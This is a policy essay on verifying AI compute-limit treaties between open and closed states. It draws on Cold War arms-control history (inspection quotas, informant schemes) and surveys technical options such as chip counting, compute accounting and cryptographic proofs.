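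A closed government can also overestimate how much inspections would harm it. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed missile inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, not to protect Soviet military power. They then accepted inspections that the military had resisted for decades.

AI makes the problem harder because the same chips serve companies, scientists and armies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed, but that a ban on building superintelligence could work even if inspections were far from ideal. Harack and colleagues say nobody could verify rules on data center computation today, but think verification could become possible within a few years of serious effort.

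### Three inspections or seven

In the dispute over a nuclear test ban, both sides tried to settle how much access was enough. The instruments of the time could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

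American officials wanted about 20 inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that they based this number on sampling 20 percent of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors picked tremors at random, they would have a 20 percent chance of visiting the site of any one secret test among them, and a higher chance of visiting at least one test site if there were several.

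| Inspections a year | One secret test | Four secret tests | Ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| 7 | 7% | 25% | 52% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 26% |

With the same invented gain and loss, seven inspections would just about deter a country from holding four secret tests a year. Three would deter it only from holding ten. This calculation probably understates what inspectors could do, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors first, such as those in regions that seldom had earthquakes. The calculation also assumes the number of unidentified tremors stayed near 100.

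Neither side kept to a fixed number of inspections. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three in August 1960, then withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies." By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again open to two or three. The Americans came down from 20 to between eight and ten, and then to seven. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

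A misunderstanding widened the gap. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister that the United States might accept two to four inspections. Dean said the only number he had mentioned was eight to ten. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) tried to clear this up and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they were in the right place. He added that he was not sure he fully understood why Khrushchev found inspections so difficult.

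One reason Khrushchev resisted inspections was that he feared exposing Soviet weakness. His suspicion of American motives was also partly justified. Burr and Montford find that American officials valued inspection as a way to open Soviet society to what Eisenhower called "qualified observers." Kennedy's precautions could have stopped an inspector from photographing an airfield on the way to the site of a tremor, but they would not have removed that wider purpose.

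In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve." They suggested setting one quota for several years so that each side could use its inspections more flexibly. But the letter, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also describes a deadlock over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number and leave the procedures for later. The Western leaders thought they could not settle the number until they knew what an inspector would be allowed to do.

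The test ban treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this eliminated the need for inspections, because each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union both went on testing underground.

American institutions made Washington refuse a treaty that it could not check, so the unequal visibility of the two societies did not trap the United States in one that only it obeyed. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had demanded an ironclad inspection system, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated a treaty by testifying against it. They had doubts about verification, but they also wanted to keep testing to maintain American superiority. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought the country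 would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention comes much closer to what Dodge and Hochberg describe. It banned germ weapons without providing for inspections. Even there, the treaty did not deprive the United States of a weapon it wanted, because President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. But the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous program for years while the United States largely kept the treaty, so the critics' fear has a precedent. Unequal visibility seems most dangerous to an open state when it signs an agreement it cannot check.

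### When the law binds only one side

The evidence that American institutions would hold the United States to a treaty is fairly good, although Congress has usually mattered more than the courts.

In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defenses. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee from 1987, argued that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty, and Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the stricter reading. Because the administration had announced its plans, Congress could block these tests without the Soviet Union having to detect a violation.

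American institutions did not prevent all cheating, however. Nixon ordered the destruction of the government's stocks of biological toxins, but a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison in a laboratory. The public learned of this in 1975, when a Senate committee investigated the agency. The amount was tiny compared with the Soviet program, and openness eventually exposed it, but that took about five years.

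Domestic law can hold a government to an agreement only while that government remains a party to it. The United States left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and Open Skies without breaking them, because each allowed withdrawal after notice. A president who found an AI treaty too restrictive could probably do the same.

AI treaties would have to control private companies as well as governments. If a laboratory wanted to exceed a limit against its government's wishes, Beijing could probably stop it more quickly than Washington could. A treaty would bind American developers only once Congress or a regulator had turned it into enforceable rules. The Associated Press reported that Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies.

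Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right that if both governments secretly decided to break a treaty, American legislators, judges and officials would have more power to stop their government than their Chinese counterparts would. Better inspection would not change this. Whether it is a disadvantage for the United States depends on how Chinese leaders see it. If they can count on these checks, they can demand less proof before accepting an American promise.

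### Openness as reassurance

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, argued in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) that an opposition party makes a government's threats easier to believe. The opposition wants to win office, so it has reason to attack a government that is bluffing. If it supports the threat, foreigners learn that the threat is probably serious. Schultz was writing about crises, but the argument also applies to treaties. If an opposition party has access to classified briefings and would gain from exposing a secret violation, its silence is more informative than a government's denial.

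The evidence on threats is mixed. In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (1999), Schultz found that countries were less likely to resist when a democracy threatened them. Downes and Sechser replied in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that many of the disputes in such data contained no real threat, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than threats by other states. They did not test whether rivals believe a democracy's promises to keep treaties. Those promises might be easier to judge over several years than a threat is in a week.

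In *An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements* (1972), Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser under Kennedy, gave a different reason to trust such promises. A government negotiates a treaty only after its departments have argued for months or years. By the end, many officials have accepted the result, and budgets and careers depend on it. To violate the treaty, leaders would have to reopen the argument and involve people who might object or reveal the violation. Chayes thought bureaucracy had some of this effect in the Soviet Union too. The Soviet Union's voluntary report in 1976 that it was late in dismantling 41 launchers fits his argument, but the radar at Krasnoyarsk does not.

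Openness reassures a rival only if the rival can make sense of the information. Finel and Lord (1999), in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency*, argued that openness can make a crisis worse. Legislators, officials and commentators contradict one another, and the press often gives belligerent remarks more attention than conciliatory ones. A foreign government that already expects hostility can easily find statements that confirm its fears.

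To see the effect of this noise in the Orland example, suppose that in any year there is a 50 percent chance that a newspaper publishes a false report of a secret Orland program, whether or not one exists. If Orland is honest, a report will appear in half of all years. If Orland is cheating, a report, true or false, will appear in 80 percent of years. In a year without a report, Corvia's suspicion falls from 30 to 15 percent, as before, but in a year with one, it rises to 41 percent. If Orland is honest, Corvia's suspicion is therefore as likely to rise as to fall in a given year.

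Soviet behavior in the early 1980s suggests that a hostile observer can go further and discount reassuring evidence altogether. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered Soviet intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack. They were to check, for example, how many lights stayed on at night in defense ministries and whether governments were collecting extra blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that he and his colleagues doubted the theory but reported what Moscow had asked for.

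Much public evidence suggested that the United States was not preparing to attack. Congress was openly fighting over new missiles, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives voted for a resolution calling for a nuclear freeze. But President Reagan was just as openly calling the Soviet Union an evil empire and increasing military spending. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons that November, in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought an attack was near, but free access to American newspapers had not led them to call off the search for signs of one.

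A rival that assumes the open society's press works like its own will also learn less from a lack of reported violations. If Corvia wrongly believes that Orland's government can silence its reporters and engineers, it will estimate a 10 percent chance that a violation there would be discovered, instead of 60 percent. After a quiet year, its suspicion of Orland will be 28 percent, the same as Orland's suspicion of Corvia.

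Soviet leaders may have found secret evidence easier to believe than the public record. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said that during the 1983 exercise he had reported that the alliance was not preparing to attack. If his account is accurate, Soviet leaders received through espionage an assurance that they could not accept from public evidence.

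## Checking AI agreements without relying on an open society

Corvia may discount what Orland's newspapers print, and Orland knows that Corvia's newspapers print only what the government allows. An AI agreement between them would be easier to trust if the evidence of compliance did not depend on a free press. Most researchers on the problem start with chips, because someone has to make, ship, house and power them in a closed state as well as an open one.

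The treaty in the earlier example requires each side to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ operations. About 79,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would take a year to reach it.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say monitors must confirm both that declared runs match their descriptions and that nobody is carrying out undeclared ones. An undeclared run could use spare time in a data center that inspectors visit every month, or chips they don't know about.

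### Counting chips from factory to data center

A country checking whether a closed society is keeping an AI agreement could search for secret data centers or count the society's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends counting chips. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, but a great many buildings could hold them. Better methods of distributed training would make the search harder still, because many small data centers could then train a model together.

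Corvia's secrecy does little to obstruct a count of its foreign-made chips, because the factories and sellers are in other countries, where monitors can read the order books. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that governments could introduce within about a year to find out where an exported chip is, who is using it and whether that use is forbidden. They focus on American export controls but say the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

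One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 kilometers of it. Shanghai is too far away for a chip there to answer that fast. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

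No foreign seller has records of the chips that Corvia makes itself. Monitors would have to count them at the factory, as Americans once watched the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk. This problem is growing in China. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can legally buy, because China was building its own. Outsiders find Chinese chips harder to count than the licensed H200s they replace.

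The count also misses smuggled chips. In November the United States and nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against AI technology smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not among the partners.

Corvia would also need to count Orland's chips, and Orland's openness would not be enough for that. A real treaty between the United States and China would have to give monitors figures that American companies now keep private, such as how many of its own chips Google has and how much compute cloud providers rent to Chinese customers.

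### Inspecting the declared sites

Governments could start inspecting declared data centers right away. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This requires no new technology, and it works as well in Corvia as in Orland once the inspectors are inside.

China already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its nuclear sites alongside two Chinese agencies, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is a limited precedent, because China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian plants to open, and the inspectors are not there to search for a hidden program.

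Keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack and colleagues advise, would reduce what inspectors accidentally learn. If Corvia's declared data centers stood in ordinary industrial parks, its generals would have less reason to fear an inspection. But this would not help with computers that the military uses for its own secret work, and a treaty that exempted those would leave a large gap.

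Inspectors may also need to visit sites they have reason to suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no government has ever used this right. One likely reason is that a government whose search finds nothing embarrasses itself and risks a search in return.

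### Recording what the chips compute

A camera inside a data center can show the chips but, like a satellite, cannot show what they are computing. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are recognizable on sight, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data center is as easy to see as a silo, but its use is as hard to identify as a fermenter's.

The main remedy is compute accounting. Each data center keeps a registry of the work its chips have done. If monitors can confirm that the listed work used nearly all the available chip time, they can conclude that too little was left for a forbidden run.

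Monitors could check the registry against records from the chips themselves, from devices that copy the data passing between chips, or from sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think records from the chips could eventually be the most precise, but only if both sides trust the hardware. China would have good reason to doubt logs from Nvidia chips, as Americans would with logs from Huawei chips. Devices outside the chips reduce this problem because both sides can examine them before installation, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without requiring both sides to trust the same processor.

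Scher and Thiergart also suggest a method that doesn't require monitors to read any code. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Engineers could connect 128 chips closely but give the group only a very slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it could not usefully join a large training run. Monitors would need access to the building to make sure nobody added a faster link, but they would learn almost nothing about the work inside. This would suit a state that fears inspectors, although Scher and Thiergart note that a government might someday want to limit the use of trained models too.

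None of these recording methods is ready to withstand a determined government. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the methods they studied, they say, need years of research. Harack and colleagues forecast that five years of serious effort would make data center rules verifiable, even if developers can split training across many sites at little cost and militaries use AI for secret work.

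Pilot projects are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is testing its methods on racks of H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo makes hardware for this work and has an interest in its success, so the attacking team's results will be better evidence than the company's description.

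### Confirming a claim without revealing the model

Suppose Corvia declares a training run and Orland wants to check the declaration. No company would give a rival its code, data and finished model to inspect, so the engineering problem is to let Orland confirm one claim, such as that the run used fewer than 10²⁷ operations, and learn nothing else.

The two sides could check a sample of the work. Corvia would save snapshots of the model at regular points during training, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat some of the steps between snapshots, chosen at random. If 10 percent of the steps were false and the computer repeated 30 of them, the sample would include at least one false step about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Monitors would need to repeat only a small part of a very large run. But this works only if repeating a false step would reveal it, and Baker and colleagues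 list tests for deliberately misleading code and data among the unsolved problems. The two sides would also need a data center that neither could secretly control, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

Cryptography offers another way to check compliance. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another party that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. For example, Corvia could run a program that adds up the operations in its training records and reports whether the total is below the threshold. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, also argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. He wants developers to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

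The mathematics works equally well in open and closed states, but a proof covers only the records that Corvia feeds into the program. If Corvia trained a second model elsewhere and kept no record of it in the system, the proof would still be correct, but Orland could not use it to rule out the second model.

The open side is also at a disadvantage because some verification methods will be ready before others. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical, and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, but a closed state can suppress them most easily. The technical layers would work more equally in Orland and Corvia, but nobody can rely on them yet. An AI treaty signed soon would therefore depend more on openness than one signed in five years.

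### How much compute could stay hidden

Accounting for the known chips limits how many could be hidden. In the earlier example, inspectors accounted for all but 50,000 of Corvia's million chips. At the same speed as before, those 50,000 chips would need about 19 months to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations.

The result is very sensitive to the first number, the estimate of a million chips. If that estimate could be 10 percent too low, Corvia could hide 150,000 chips, three times as many as before, and the forbidden run would take a little over six months.

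Small gaps in the accounting also add up. Suppose the total is exactly a million chips, but the registries leave 3 percent of the computing time on the 950,000 known chips unexplained. That is as much computing as 28,500 more chips could do. Adding the 50,000 missing chips gives 78,500, just short of the 79,000 needed to finish the run within a year.

Real estimates for China are much less precise than these. ChinaTalk's central estimate of smuggled chips was about 450,000, but its high estimate was 1.35 million. If China declared only the central number and the high estimate was correct, nearly 900,000 chips would be undeclared, enough to finish the run in about a month. A treaty would have to start with a far better inventory than outsiders now have.

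Domestic production raises the limit over time. An error in the starting inventory stays the same size, but a factory secretly making 50,000 chips a year would keep adding to the hidden stock. As China makes more of the fast memory that now constrains Huawei's output, monitors will have to rely more on access to the factories.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The table assumes, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. It shows how long hidden chips would need to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁷ operations to train when the treaty began.

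| Years after signing | Operations needed | With 10,000 hidden chips | With 50,000 | With 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 2,900 days | 580 days | 190 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 960 days | 190 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 320 days | 64 days | 21 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 110 days | 21 days | 7 days |

After three years, 10,000 hidden chips could do in under four months what would have taken them about eight years at the start. The treaty would not forbid this training run, because it would now be far below the threshold. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection. Daley adds that some models become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which involves no training run.

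In one respect, the table makes the treaty look weaker than it would be. The example rule requires only declaration and monitoring, so Orland's declared runs could keep growing. A hidden model that matched the best of three years earlier would be of limited use to Corvia if everyone else had since built better ones. It would matter much more under a treaty that stopped the largest runs, because the hidden model might then be the best in the world.

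Searching for buildings could catch some of what the chip count misses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that monitors could detect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is a single analysis, and it doesn't establish the smallest site searchers could find. The paper also has little on efforts to conceal a site, which would matter most in a closed state. A government could also give searchers smaller targets by spreading 150,000 chips over many sites, though it would need more people and equipment to run them.

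### Research that needs few chips

A limit on large training runs does not cover the research that makes training more efficient. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those improvements were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

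Scher was studying a much stricter agreement than the example treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence and ban some kinds of research. Scher lists 28 ways to check the research ban. He concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem, because they can both test new ideas and run AI systems that do research. While researchers are human, an investigator can at least keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the work, but once AI systems can do it, a secret program may need only chips.

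Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a hidden laboratory would be tempted to test its best ones on a big cluster. Under a treaty, big clusters would be monitored, so Scher proposes reviewing the code of large training runs for methods that nobody has published or declared. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing secret research.

This check would work in a closed state as long as the hidden program needed the monitored clusters. It would be useless if Corvia had enough secret chips to train the model as well. The check might be harder to carry out on the open side, because the leading American laboratories publish less about their training than Chinese ones do, so a reviewer would find more unfamiliar but legal methods in American code. Scher suggests having an automated system read the code and report only suspicious findings, but both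 governments would have to trust that system.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley objects to the idea that better technology will let states check more while revealing less. A rival can use the same software that spots a forbidden training run to draw conclusions from harmless compliance reports. A series of reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. The rival can also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI, so a government has to judge today how much a future system might extract from them.

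He expects this to start a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which makes the other side less sure that it is complying. The other side's officials then demand more access, and the first state becomes more afraid of spying. Better monitoring tools can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Unequal openness probably affects both sides of this cycle. Corvia could learn more from Orland's compliance reports by combining them with company accounts, job advertisements and scientific papers. Orland has less to combine with Corvia's reports, but it also knows less to begin with, so it might learn something new from each one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

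Daley proposes that a monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He calls this design rule filterability. He acknowledges that researchers have shown how to limit leaks of that other information only in six narrow tasks, and not against a hostile government.

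Politicians can exploit the remaining doubt. During the nuclear test ban debate, scientists pointed out that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its seismic signal, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. Opponents of the ban assumed the easiest conditions for cheating, and supporters stressed the difficulties. The same could happen with hidden chips. A critic and a supporter of an AI treaty could each cite a correctly calculated figure, the critic from the lower right corner of the table above and the supporter from the upper left.

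Daley wants both countries to test monitoring methods together before either has a treaty position to defend. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing methods later used in the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. AI is changing too fast for that schedule, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

### What Chinese and Western researchers accept

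On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They agree that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its safety commitments, and that governments can turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that outsiders can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

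They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, which fits Daley's case for joint testing.

The paper does not bind either government, and the official talks are far less advanced. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how anyone would monitor this, TechRadar reports. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two leaders agreed on in September have no means of verification or enforcement. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that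 the channel was not yet operating.

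## Informants, interviews and whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Chip counts and cryptographic proofs can test what a government declares, but they reveal little about undeclared programs. The engineers who work on those programs know about them. In the late 1950s several American scholars proposed reaching such insiders through a treaty that would ask citizens everywhere to report their own governments' violations to an international authority. If this worked, people in a closed society could supply some of the evidence that reporters and legislators supply in an open one.

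In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), Columbia University professor Seymour Melman argued that informants could expose a secret weapons program because it needs so many people. He estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate any of the world's larger countries, would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of work. Inspectors could overlook a factory. In one case he described, arms makers had hidden a workshop in a tannery that smelled so bad that the inspectors would not go in. But anyone who worked there could have told them about it, and a single defector could expose the whole program.

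Melman called his plan "inspection by the people." The treaty would make reporting a legal duty, and inspectors would get radio time and newspaper space to explain it. They would also publish lists of suspicious signs, such as parts machined to the precision that missile gyroscopes need. Informants would write to the inspectors by ordinary mail. To find out whether the police were intercepting the letters, inspectors would constantly mail test letters to themselves from around the country, using papers, inks and glues that would show tampering. They would automatically protect anyone who reported a violation and, if necessary, help that person move abroad.

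Lewis Bohn had worked out a similar idea in a 1956 memorandum at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. He wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the international agency (Rotblat, *Societal Verification*, 1993). A government that failed to publicize this law would commit a major violation. Bohn also wanted telephone offices where people could call anonymously even if the police were tapping the lines (Portnoy, *Arms Control Procedure*, 1971). The RAND paper *Psychological inspection* (1960) summed up the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places." Inspectors would concentrate on people at various levels who were likely to know about violations, questioning officials as well as waiting for volunteers.

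The physicist Leo Szilard described the most detailed scheme for insider reporting in a satirical story, published in 1961, in which dolphins advise scientists on disarmament. Any great power could leave his imaginary treaty at any time, so the treaty did not have to specify inspections. Each government had to convince the others in its own way that it was not cheating. The Soviet leader would go on television, call any violation the work of "overzealous subordinates," and tell scientists and engineers that reporting it was their patriotic duty.

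In Szilard's story, a Soviet informant could walk into a control commission office with his whole family and make a statement. If the commission thought he had revealed a violation, his own government had to deposit $1 million for him at once, and could recover it only by proving him wrong. He could then leave the country. If he stayed, he had to appear at the office every six months to show that nobody had shot or arrested him, and he received part of his money each time. Arresting an informant was also a violation, and reporting the arrest earned another $1 million.

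Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, revived these ideas after the Cold War under the name societal verification. He thought technical checks that were 90 to 95 percent effective were good enough for most weapons, but not for a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a few hidden bombs would give a cheater great power. He kept the legal duty to report but doubted the value of rewards, which might encourage false reports. He also proposed that organizations of scientists keep registers of their colleagues and watch for any who changed jobs or stopped publishing. Georgy Flyorov had noticed the American bomb project in a similar way in 1942.

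### Would people report?

In 1958 pollsters working for Melman's study asked people in six countries whether they would report someone who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. Eighty percent of Americans said yes, as did 83 percent of Japanese and 50 percent of Britons. Among scientists and engineers, 84 percent said yes, compared with 69 percent of others, though scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 percent of the sample.

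These answers probably overstate how many people would report their own government. Portnoy pointed out that the question asked about "someone" in the respondent's country, which could mean a criminal gang. He also thought a legal duty to report would not help much, because people who get contradictory signals from their government usually do nothing.

According to Portnoy, the method works only if people are willing to report, have a safe channel, can recognize a violation, and can reach an authority that can tell true reports from false ones. Whether people can recognize a violation depends on the treaty. Thousands of people would notice a large new missile force, but a small group could assemble a few warheads that fit in suitcases.

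For the fourth condition, he pointed to the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received about 4,600 complaints since 1953. It had rejected about 95 percent without even asking the accused government for comment, and only about 18 cases had reached the last stage. An arms control body could filter reports in a similar way. But Portnoy wanted to send them to the rival power to compare with its own intelligence, so a mistaken report could give away a legitimate military secret.

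### The objection from repression

People report least where the punishment for reporting is worst. Melman acknowledged that, under his own plan, inspectors in the Soviet Union would have to do almost all the work themselves as long as citizens could not safely criticize their government. Nikita Khrushchev was more encouraging. When a scientist asked him in September 1960 whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, he replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time." He risked nothing by promising this, and nobody made him keep the promise.

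Rotblat tried to answer the objection using Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to join a treaty with a duty to report, other states would assume it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and investigators would need only a few genuine reports. This explains why a dictator might sign the treaty, but it doesn't explain why an Iraqi engineer would risk making a report at one of the offices.

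In the earlier example without inspectors, a secret program had a 60 percent chance of discovery within a year in Orland and a 10 percent chance in Corvia. If a reporting scheme doubles the rate at which insiders expose secrets in both countries, the chances rise to 84 and 19 percent, and the gap widens from 50 percentage points to 65.

But the size of the gap does not determine whether the scheme is worth having. With the gain and penalty used earlier, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 25 percent. If the scheme tripled the chance in Corvia to 27 percent, it would deter cheating there. If Corvia's police frightened nearly everyone into silence, the chance would stay near 10 percent and the scheme would add almost nothing. Repression therefore weakens the method in Corvia but does not necessarily make it worse than having no scheme.

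### Insiders who talked

| Insider | What he revealed | Whom he told | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleg Penkovskiy, Soviet colonel | How few missiles the Soviet Union had, 1961 | American and British intelligence | The Soviet Union executed him |
| Vladimir Vetrov, KGB engineer | The Soviet system for collecting technology, 1981 | French intelligence | The Soviet Union executed him |
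| Vladimir Pasechnik, Soviet biologist | The secret germ weapons program, 1989 | British intelligence | He settled in Britain |
| Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law | Iraqi weapons programs, 1995 | UN inspectors and foreign intelligence in Jordan | He went home and died in an attack within days |
| Mordechai Vanunu, Israeli nuclear technician | Israel's nuclear weapons work, 1986 | A London newspaper | Israeli agents abducted him, and he served 18 years in prison |
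| Frederic Whitehurst, FBI scientist | Unsound forensic work, 1990s | His superiors, then outsiders | The FBI suspended him and later paid him a settlement |

The four men from closed states all gave their information to foreigners, whom they had unusual opportunities to meet. Penkovskiy traveled to London and Paris with Soviet delegations, Vetrov had served in Paris, Pasechnik defected during a trip to France, and Kamel drove to Jordan. An engineer who never leaves a closed city has no such chance, so the right to travel may matter more than a reward. These cases include only people who got their message out, and nobody knows how many others tried and failed.

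Pasechnik's case shows how slowly evidence from informants can emerge. The Soviet germ weapons program employed thousands of people, yet he did not defect until 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

Vanunu's treatment shows that an open society can harshly punish an insider for revealing a military secret. Rotblat cited him and the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov as people who suffered for putting humanity above national law. Openness did more to keep Vanunu's information from being suppressed than to protect him, since a newspaper in another open country could print it.

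Kamel also told the UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq had hidden, but paid much less attention to this part of his testimony. An informant's accusations may persuade a suspicious rival more easily than his reassurances do.

### Questioning people who have not volunteered

Interviews can reach people who would never approach an inspector. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi officials and scientists in private, and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported that the people he had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Some later agreed to talk alone. Iraqi scientists generally denied that the weapons existed, and they were right, but their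 denials did little to change minds in Washington. A denial gives little reassurance when the person would be in danger for admitting that the weapons existed.

Lie detectors would not reliably reveal a hidden program if inspectors tested large numbers of people. Suppose a test is right 90 percent of the time, roughly the accuracy that laboratory studies of the polygraph were reporting by the early 1960s. If inspectors test 1,000 people in an honest country, it will wrongly flag about 100. If ten of the 1,000 are hiding a program, it will flag about nine of the ten and 99 others, or 108 in total. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight. The test would be more useful on ten laboratory directors who would have to know about a secret program. It would flag about nine of them if one existed and about one if it did not.

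### Whistleblowers in AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes using whistleblowers to help governments find hidden AI chips, alongside measures such as mandatory reporting and surprise inspections. Whistleblowers and interviews would also help enforce the proposed ban on dangerous research, which counting chips would often fail to detect.

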